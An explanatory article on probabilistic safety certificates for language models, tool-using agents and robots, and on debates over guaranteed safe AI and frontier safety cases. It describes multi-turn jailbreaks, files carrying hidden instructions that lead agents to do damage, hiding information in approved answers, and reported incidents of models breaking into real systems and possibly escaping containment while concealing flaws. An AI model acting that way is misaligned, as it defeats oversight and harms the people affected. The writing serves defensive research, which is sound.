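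The experiments show that a text can satisfy the classifier without reading as positive. In the first, Llama 3 8B continued one opening sentence 100 times under each filter. Miyaoka and Inoue describe all the filtered texts as positive, but one blacklist text ends with "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." In the second, GPT-5-mini rated how positive the texts generated from 50 openings were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.24 without a filter to only between 0.35 and 0.39 for γ up to 0.8, although the rule keeps the classifier's score nonnegative. With γ = 1, which does not allow the score to fall, the average reached 0.66, but one text ended in a string of cheerful hashtags.

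The advantage over a blacklist is also uncertain. In the first experiment, the blacklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per text, while the barrier filters rejected 138 and 162. In the second, the blacklist rejected 368, while the barrier filters with γ between 0.2 and 0.8 rejected 299 to 575.

A filter that checks every token can reject a sentence that starts badly but ends well, so Miyaoka and Inoue also tried a version that checks three tokens at a time. *RBCBF* treats a harmful ending as risk that has built up over the text, and it can roll back to an earlier point and correct the token probabilities there.

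Miyaoka and Inoue point out that a developer could add a second filter, such as one for readability, without retraining the model. But there might be no token that both filters permit. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues more generally that researchers are producing safety mechanisms for agents faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them.

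### Hidden activations and a safety budget

The state can also be the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *BarrierSteer* (2026) treats safety classifiers trained on these activations as control barrier functions, and steers the activations during generation when they move toward the unsafe side. Here too, a guarantee can apply only to the boundary the classifier learned.

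A theorem in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* shows that, in a continuous-time model of text generation, control over the first token alone makes any function that meets mild assumptions a control barrier function. A filter could therefore keep a score that measures toxicity poorly within its limits just as well as one that measures it accurately.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat generation as a constrained decision process. A cost function gives each partial reply a nonnegative safety cost, and the total must stay within a budget. They add the remaining budget z to the state. Without discounting, each step subtracts the latest cost from z, and the objective becomes infinite once z reaches 0. A policy with a finite expected objective must therefore exceed the budget with probability 0, since any positive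 probability of an infinite objective would make the expectation infinite.

The proof shows that a policy with finite expected cost is safe "almost surely", but not that the program finds such a policy. The practical version replaces infinity with a large number and searches a limited set of candidate replies. One variant also trains a small network on the activations to estimate future costs. In tests, 91.04 percent of replies were safe for Alpaca-7B and 100 percent for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. Language models also supplied the cost functions in these tests, so "safe" again means safe according to a trained model.

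### A learned summary of the conversation

Some users lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns, and a filter that checks one message at a time can miss this. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) therefore model the whole conversation. They encode each user message and model reply as a vector. One network updates a state of 768 numbers after each user message, and another predicts the model's encoded reply from that state.

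GPT-4o rated every reply in the training data from 1 to 5, where 5 means unsafe. Hu and colleagues used these ratings to train a safety predictor h, whose value is the predicted probability of a 5 minus the highest predicted probability of any safe rating. The barrier function at a state is the largest value of h, plus a safety margin, over all messages the user might reasonably send next. According to their theorem, the model stays safe if, at every turn, the barrier function is negative and remains negative after any such message. This is a worst-case condition, so it contains no expected value.

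Nobody has verified the condition for all states and messages. Hu and colleagues only train for it, using losses on recorded conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. They assume that each recorded message was the most dangerous one possible at that turn. The proof also assumes that a reply is safe if it is predicted to be safe. In use, the filter computes h for the message the user has sent and blocks the message if h is too high.

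The evidence that the filter works is therefore experimental. The table shows results for 200 harmful requests, with the range across three kinds of attack, and for a separate set of harmless prompts.

| Model | Successful attacks, no filter | Successful attacks, with filter | Harmless prompts refused, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.5–72.5% | 3.5–32.5% | 0.4%, 2.6% |
| GPT-5 | 32.5–35.5% | 4.0–15.0% | 5.2%, 12.2% |
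| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0–54.0% | 11.0–30.0% | 3.5%, 7.4% |

The filter also helps against attacks missing from its training data. A version trained without two of the three kinds of attack still reduced the success rates of those two against Llama 3 8B, from 42.5 to 17.5 percent and from 40.5 to 15 percent. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged these results, so any error it makes consistently would go undetected.

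The filter is very sensitive to its threshold. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-4o scored 85 percent when the filter blocked messages with h above 0, and 63 percent when it blocked those above −0.001. At least 22 percent of these harmless questions therefore have h between −0.001 and 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. This may be because the training losses stop penalising a safe message as soon as h falls below 0. But the filter gives much less protection with the threshold at 0 than at −0.001. At 0, the most successful attack on GPT-4o still worked 64.5 percent of the time.

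### Facts about the environment

An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as programs that read, write or delete files. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) takes the state from the agent's environment instead of its text. In the paper's main example, the state records whether the agent is in a protected directory, has write permission, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive call. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 states. The agent can make six kinds of call, including HALT, which ends the episode safely.

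A filter between the model and the tools permits certain calls in each state. To bound the probability of harm, Baheri and Wei use dynamic programming, as in the recursion for the exact failure probability, but take the worst case twice. With k calls left, the bound at a state s that is neither unsafe nor halted is

V_k(s) = max_a max_q Σ q(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum is over possible next states s′. The first maximum is over the permitted calls a, as if the language model were an opponent who always picks the most dangerous one. The second is over all transition probabilities q that the logged data cannot rule out at the chosen confidence level. V is 1 at unsafe states and 0 after HALT.

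The expected value of V_{k−1} at the next state is at most V_k(s), whichever permitted call the model makes. V is therefore a supermartingale along a run, and the functions V_k form a barrier certificate with a separate function for each step. The example has only 96 pairs of state and call, so the program can check the expected-decrease condition for all of them without a grid or Lipschitz constants.

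The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. One method treated the logged frequencies as exact and certified that the risk was zero, but an adversarial controller still caused harm in every trial despite the method's filter. Baheri and Wei's method treats the outcome of a call as completely uncertain if the logs do not cover that call in the given state, and blocks the call if it could lead to harm. It blocked only 4.2 percent of the pairs of state and call.

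They then ran seven controllers behind the same filter for 150 episodes each: the scripted agent, and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes at two settings. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a file contained hidden instructions to do damage. Without the filter, up to 84.7 percent of a controller's episodes ended in harm. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes did, so the average rate of harm is at most 0.29 percent with 95 percent confidence. One model completed its task in 38.7 percent of episodes with the filter and 3.3 percent without it, because after a blocked call it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

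The certified bound does not depend on trials with language models. It holds with 95 percent confidence over the logs if the engineer has listed every possible result of each call and the chosen facts make the process Markov. The bound can be loose, as in a separate test on a grid with known probabilities, where the certified risk was 7.2 percent and the exact worst-case risk was 0.9 percent.

### Obstacles to a full proof

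A grid over the 768-number dialogue state would have about 10²³¹ points, even with only two points per dimension. Kong and colleagues verified neural certificates with at most five variables. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a theoretical limit on certification methods, which it defines as procedures that list agents and never list an unsafe one. If agents can use a tool that runs arbitrary programs, every such method misses some safe agents. A proof about one particular agent is still possible, and Baheri and Wei avoid the problem by analysing 16 states of the environment instead of the agent.

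Unlike gusts of wind, user messages do not behave like draws from a fixed distribution, because a user can read a refusal and rephrase the request. If a defence let through 4 percent of independent attempts, a user who tried 50 times would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The usual solution is to assume the worst case, but if that covers all possible messages, there may be no conversation that counts as safe. Hu and colleagues therefore consider only "reasonable" messages, which in practice means those that known attack methods produce. Baheri and Wei can assume the full worst case because a user affects the environment only through the agent's calls, and their bound covers every permitted sequence of calls.

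Memory can break the Markov property. The full text of a reply is a complete state, but a short summary may omit something that matters ten turns later. An agent that saves notes to a file carries memory into its next session, so even the full text of one session may not be a complete state. Hu and colleagues note that dialogue is not Markov in the visible messages, and they rely on training to put the missing information into the hidden state.

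Baheri and Wei calculate how much leftover memory can raise the bound. If, for the same state and call, different histories change the probabilities of the next state by at most η in total, the bound rises by at most Tη/2 over T calls. To limit this increase to at most 1 percentage point over ten calls, η must be at most 0.002. Their statistical test is far less precise than that. It did detect the removal of the fact about confirmation, but they stress that such a test can refute a choice of facts and never prove it adequate. Leftover memory adds nothing to the bound where the filter makes harm unreachable through any listed result.

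Developers replace their models every few months, and a certificate for one set of weights does not cover the next. Hu and colleagues trained their dialogue dynamics on GPT-3.5-turbo and used them to protect other models, with varying success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate of one kind of attack fell only from 37 to 30 percent. Baheri and Wei's certificate remains valid for a new model because the proof covers every controller that the filter could face, but the proof has to be redone if the tools, the permissions or the definition of harm change.

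The hardest obstacle is probably harm that depends on events outside the text. The same reply about a drug dose can be correct for an adult and kill a child, and a classifier given only the conversation cannot distinguish the two cases unless someone mentions the patient's age. Facts about the environment help with direct effects, such as a deleted file, but Baheri and Wei's filter would allow a confirmed write even if the new contents were wrong. Covering such harms would require a model of the people and systems that the output affects, which some proposals for general AI aim to provide.

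### Robots, permissions and budgets

These obstacles matter much less when a language model commands a machine with simple dynamics. In their tutorial, Wang and colleagues find that the choice of certificate method depends largely on the number of state variables and whether the dynamics have an explicit formula. A small drone has the same dynamics whether a person or a language model chooses its route. A safety filter needs a monitor that judges each command, a fallback controller, and a rule for intervening. The proof then covers the drone and the filter, so the language model can be any size.

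*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes an arrangement in which a barrier filter overrides or adjusts the model's commands before they reach the physical system. A language model can also help build the filter. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model writes barrier functions for a driving simulation, while a separate method controls the probability of failure. Barrier functions with quite different shapes led to the same trajectories in the simulation. The monitored robot policy π0.5 is a harder case because its barrier function was too large to verify.

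Some software environments are equally well suited because their rules are known exactly. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a user's notes and may delete only drafts older than 30 days. The state records the date, content and owner of every file, and each operation has formal conditions. The language model proposes an action, and a small checked program blocks it unless the conditions hold. This check works like a deterministic certificate as long as the real file system matches the record.

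Permission systems depend on similar assumptions. *PACE* (2026) proves that every effect of a certified action has a valid permission if permissions come only from authenticated requests, the description of the action covers its actual effects, and the system applies every required check. The proof does not rule out secret information influencing what the agent does elsewhere.

A budget can turn a small risk per action into a bound for a whole task. Suppose an agent places orders through a payment system that charges twice with a probability of at most 0.0001 per order, whatever the order and whatever happened before. A filter allows 100 orders per task. Let B be 0.0001 times the number of orders left, and 1 after a double charge. With n orders left, the expected value of B after the next order is at most

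0.0001 · 1 + 0.9999 · 0.0001 · (n − 1),

which is less than the present value, 0.0001 · n. Every other action leaves B unchanged. B is therefore a barrier certificate, and the probability of any double charge during the task is at most 1 percent, for any language model and any user. The figure of 0.0001 has to cover every cause of a double charge, though. If the agent sends an order again because the confirmation is slow, the fault is not in the payment system, and the filter would also have to reject repeated order numbers.

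## Resting the safety of general AI on world models and proofs

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that powerful AI systems should come with a proof that, under an explicit model of the world, the probability of harm stays below a set limit. A certificate gives the same kind of evidence for a controller. The group includes the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Alessandro Abate, who has also worked on supermartingale certificates. They argue that tests can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none is left. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day.

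The proposal has three components. The world model describes the effects of the AI's outputs mathematically. The safety specification says which effects are acceptable, ideally with risk limits that society has agreed on. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. An output takes effect only if the verifier approves it, so the AI can remain a black box. The filter that Baheri and Wei placed between a language model and its tools works in a similar way.

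In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The set can represent quantities with no known probabilities, such as the monthly demand in the water-tank example. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes that number or a range that contains it. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted set. For the pendulum, the world model consists of f and d, and ψ is the probability of ever entering X_u. A barrier certificate B proves that this probability lies between 0 and B(x₀).

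### Where barrier certificates fit

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. Ad hoc testing is Level 1 and automated search for failures is Level 4. At Level 8, a formula gives how much of the state space the search has not covered. Level 9 requires "a sound bound on the probability of failure", and a proof that the probability is zero counts as one. At Level 10, the proof must also be short enough for people to read and check.

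The paper does not name barrier functions or supermartingales, but a verified barrier certificate meets the description of Level 9. Certificates learned from sampled trajectories seem closer to Level 8, because their bounds hold only with a stated confidence. The one-line identity for x²/4 would reach Level 10, but a neural certificate with hundreds of thousands of cells would not. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people then need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

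World models and specifications have separate scales. A trained black-box simulator is a Level 1 world model, a causal model that experts have fully audited is Level 3, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics is Level 4. A hand-written rule for a limited property, such as an angle beyond 30 degrees, is a Level 3 specification, and a Level 7 specification would capture everything people want in every context.

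A high level on one scale does not raise the level on the others. For example, the neural network that Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues fitted to pendulum data is a Level 1 world model, but their barrier certificate for it is a Level 9 proof. A safety case that reported only the proof's level would leave out the weaker part of the evidence, the world model.

### The British research programme

The largest public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part of the programme would develop the mathematics and software, another would train AI systems to use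 them, and a third would apply the results to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

Barrier and supermartingale certificates belong to the mathematical part of ARIA's programme. Under this part, ARIA funded Mirco Giacobbe's project "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic" at the University of Birmingham. The current programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), lists barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales among the forms of evidence that the programme's modelling language should be able to express.

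The plans have changed a great deal since 2024. ARIA's call for the training part (2025) offered £1 million to up to five teams to prepare proposals, and then £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. ARIA cancelled the larger award shortly before applications closed, and the money went to the mathematical tools instead. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that each new frontier model had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no team would have been selected.

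In the following months ARIA also dropped the second round of its call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA says the pace of AI progress prompted the change and had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

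ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is also inviting more teams, through an open call, to write security software with machine-checked proofs. These teams must state their assumptions and the attacks they consider, and a separate team will try to break each system.

So far, the reported results from the physical applications are preparatory. A project on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. The move to cybersecurity also postpones the test that matters most for barrier certificates, because software proofs usually rule out failure and need no distribution of disturbances. Ammann still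 intends to extend the work to physical systems, including controllers with a monitor and a certified backup, as the tools mature.

### What AI theorem provers change

The case for the proposal has become stronger in one respect, because AI has become better at producing formal proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong guarantees took a lot of work even for simple properties of software, and hoped that AI would take over much of it. By early 2025, the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, had risen from 26 to 63 percent within a year. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, and the proof had been formalized in Lean a day later, as OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, released the same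 month, also came with a machine-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Nobody has to trust the AI that found such a proof, because the kernel rejects a wrong step whether the AI made a mistake or was trying to deceive. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple points out that a kernel is also a better training signal than a set of tests. A proof has to cover every case, including those where a program that passes the tests could still fail.

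For a barrier certificate, this helps support the premises that the theorem is true and that the verifier checked its conditions correctly. AI could formalise the remaining theory for continuous time, write certified checkers and search for better certificates. It may also find ways to divide a large system into parts small enough to verify.

The remaining difficulty is the amount of checking. Ammann describes neural certificates as taking far less work to check than to find, and expects the checker to stay small. But even a small checker has to confirm the bounds in every cell. For a certificate as large as the five-variable one from Kong and colleagues, that could take too long, so AI would also have to find certificates with a simpler structure.

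Better proofs reduce the total doubt only slightly if most of it is not about the proof. Suppose an assessor has 1 percent doubt about a certificate with p = 10⁻⁶, and 0.3 percentage points of that doubt concern the theorem and the check. If machine-checked proofs removed those 0.3 points entirely, the supported bound would fall only from about 1 percent to about 0.7 percent. The remaining doubt is mainly about whether the model and the unsafe set are right.

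AI can help with modelling too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which people can read, and could look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. But the protection against mistakes and deception does not extend to modelling. In the linear example with failure at |x| ≥ 2, assuming a noise level of 0.1 instead of 0.2 lowers the proved failure probability over 100 steps from 0.0055 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. An AI rewarded for small proved probabilities could lower its result by a factor of about 400,000 just by assuming the lower noise level, and the kernel would accept both proofs.

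For this reason, Ammann has argued against fully automating world modelling and wants people to be able to audit the models. Similarly, according to the 2026 thesis, trust will probably concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up. Auditing could then become the bottleneck, because AI agents can produce models much faster than experts can check them against measurements.

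### Can anyone model biology or society?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Ammann wrote before becoming the programme's director, contains the most detailed dispute about the proposal. Ammann was answering Andrew Dickson, who argued in 2024 that formal verification would not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated".

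Dickson objects that a proof can cover only a simplified model of the world, and that no adequate model exists for the threats that matter most. Showing that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on a human body. Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. It can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. If the model includes everything that could happen, and perhaps more, a safety proof about it also holds for the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, by having the verifier cover every behaviour in a permitted set.

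This is the same principle as in certificates for a range of models, and it is mathematically sound. But a model that allows enough behaviour to be correct may allow so much that no useful action is safe under it. Suppose a driverless car's model lets a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, a jogging pace. Someone standing 1.5 metres from the car's path could be in it half a second later. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared is certain to stop in that time only if it is travelling at 9 kilometres per hour or less. To permit normal traffic, the model has to exclude some sudden movements that people are capable of, or give them a low probability. The proof then depends on evidence about how pedestrians behave.

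Ammann proposes a way to check DNA without simulating the body. It would model each pair of viral protein and cell-surface protein within a tiny patch of membrane, to see whether any protein that a virus codes for could help it enter a human cell. Because the model is cautious, it would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that a defence built on this is beyond current capabilities. The unsafe set would also be incomplete, because it would omit viruses that could harm people without entering human cells, such as one that causes a famine by destroying wheat.

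Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes a more modest version in a comment on the reply. A committee would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine won't make any others. This looks feasible because the world model only has to cover the machine and its software. But the committee would have to make the biological judgement about which sequences are safe, and the proof wouldn't cover that judgement. The 2024 paper went further, giving the example of an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful use stays below a bound.

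Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because an attacker needs to predict only the path it has chosen and can correct its plan along the way, while a verifier has to cover every path to harm.

Their more general reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a reviewer can challenge a written assumption. But tests on a real system are still necessary, because they also exercise assumptions that nobody wrote down.

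### Initial conditions and the strength of the guarantee

Dickson's objection about measurement is weaker. Dickson argues that a proof would need detailed data about the starting state of the relevant part of the world, which nobody can collect for a human body. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need exact starting data. Barrier certificates support this answer, because the bound holds for every state in X₀ and the operator only has to know that the system starts somewhere in that set. For the pendulum, a sensor can confirm that the angle is within 3 degrees. For a human body or an economy, X₀ would have to be very wide and the bound would probably be vacuous, so the objection still applies there as a problem of modelling.

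Dickson reads the proposal's advocates as expecting failure rates of zero in the physical world. Ammann points out that a proof can also establish a bound above zero, as Level 9 allows. How useful such a bound is depends on the application. A 1 percent limit on the probability of failure per request would be of little use for a DNA synthesis machine, because an attacker could submit a hundred requests.

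The 2024 paper gives a simple rule for model errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an hour of balancing, or 72,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives a lower bound of 93 percent. The rule suits errors that occur afresh at each step, such as an unmodelled knock. If the model has the wrong motor strength, the error is present from the start, so the assessor should count that uncertainty once for the whole run. In both cases, the probability of error needs separate evidence, because neither the rule nor the proof provides any.

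Critics also worry that a clever AI could hide harmful information in an approved answer. Ammann proposes proving that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline, a choice that carries one bit of information. But few practical tasks have a unique solution. If a delivery company would accept any of a million schedules, the AI's choice among them can carry about 20 bits, and 50 such answers can carry a message of 125 characters. Ammann suggests limiting this information instead of requiring uniqueness, but a designer would then need evidence about how much is harmless.

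### Few precedents, and a narrower scope

Dickson finds few precedents for proofs about AI in the physical world. Engineers used formal methods on the Perseverance Mars lander's software, but their proof covered only its internal correctness. It did not show that the landing would succeed or that the computer would not short-circuit.

The strongest precedent on the other side, also about software, comes from a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Formally verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, among them a crewed helicopter. This shows that proofs can hold up against attackers when the world model describes a computer, but not that they can do so when it describes a disease or a market.

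Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot can win matches against people, so a simple model can be good enough to act on. But Ammann acknowledges that the simulation has no certified error limit. It therefore could not support a proof about the real robot, although a monitor could detect deviations and switch to a backup.

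In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware" and objects that its advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue for its importance. In the reply, Ammann concedes much of this. He excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, and he excludes chatbots because natural language is too open for a formal specification. He recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and similar domains, and argues that many narrow applications could together make society much harder to attack.

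That argument is plausible for cybersecurity, where one verified component can protect millions of devices. But it is a different claim from a guarantee about a general AI system, and no developer appears to have published such a guarantee in the two and a half years since the paper. In early 2025, a defender of the proposal answered the charge that it was vaporware by saying that less than a year had passed and that funded projects would test it. Because ARIA changed its plan, the current tests are mostly about software, so they will not settle the dispute over biology and society.

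Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, which a monitor can test.

Dickson's last objection is that nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, supported by tamper-resistant hardware. This extends the kind of check that a checksum provides for a controller's weights to the rest of the machine, but the hardware then needs its own evidence. The 2026 thesis still lists the problem as an open challenge.

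### How frontier developers argue now

Developers of the most capable general models currently rely on other evidence. They use capability evaluations to test whether a model could cause serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing harmful aims itself. They also block dangerous requests with filters and other safeguards, and monitor models in use for misbehaviour. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases for its models. The company also requires one review before its staff can use a research model and another before release. It reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

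A proof could support some of the claims in such a case. The table gives examples, not all of which come from OpenAI.

| Claim | What a proof could cover | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives no useful help with cyberattacks | Nothing at present | The skill of users and the weaknesses of their targets |
| Every reply passes through a safety filter | The software that routes replies | Whether the filter recognises harmful replies |
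| A training job cannot reach the internet | The configured network has no route out | Whether the real network matches the configuration |
| A halt order stops output within 35 seconds | The timing of the software and the chance that every stop message is lost | Faults that affect all the messages |
| An agent stays within its budget | The payment and permission software | Whether the purchases do harm |

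Most of these proofs would be deterministic, because software either has a route to the internet or does not. A supermartingale helps where chance enters, as with lost messages. Suppose the halt system sends a stop message every second, and each message is lost with a probability of at most 0.3, whatever happened before. With n messages left, let B be 0.3ⁿ, and let it be 0 once a message has arrived. The expected next value is at most

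0.3 · 0.3ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.7 · 0 = 0.3ⁿ,

so B is a barrier certificate, and the probability that all 35 messages are lost is at most 0.3³⁵, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

No real network is that reliable. A cut cable loses every message, and if this happens in one halt out of 10,000, the true probability of failure is at least 10⁻⁴. "Whatever happened before" is then false, because one lost message makes the next loss almost certain. A better design would let output through only while the job keeps receiving fresh permission, so a cut cable would also stop the output.

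A false premise about the environment can do more damage. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes incidents in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems.

Someone could have proved beforehand that no sequence of actions in the simulated network could damage a real computer. The proof would have been correct and easy to find, because the model contained no real computers. A stronger theorem prover or a smaller p would not have helped. The mistake affected every run in the misconfigured environment, so it belongs to the doubt about the premises and not to the risk per run. A program inside the environment could have revealed the mistake by trying to contact an outside address before each test. One success would have refuted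 the premise.

Proofs about containment could still be valuable as a backup to claims about how the model behaves. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model would try to escape, and a 1 percent chance that its verified containment has a flaw it could use. If the two are independent, the probability of an escape is 0.1 percent. But a capable model might look for flaws first and try to escape only if it finds one. The attempts would then occur mainly when the containment is flawed, and the probability of an escape could be as high as 1 percent. By contrast, gusts of wind hit a drone whether or not its certificate has errors. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment for such flaws, but a model that would try to escape might not report what it found.
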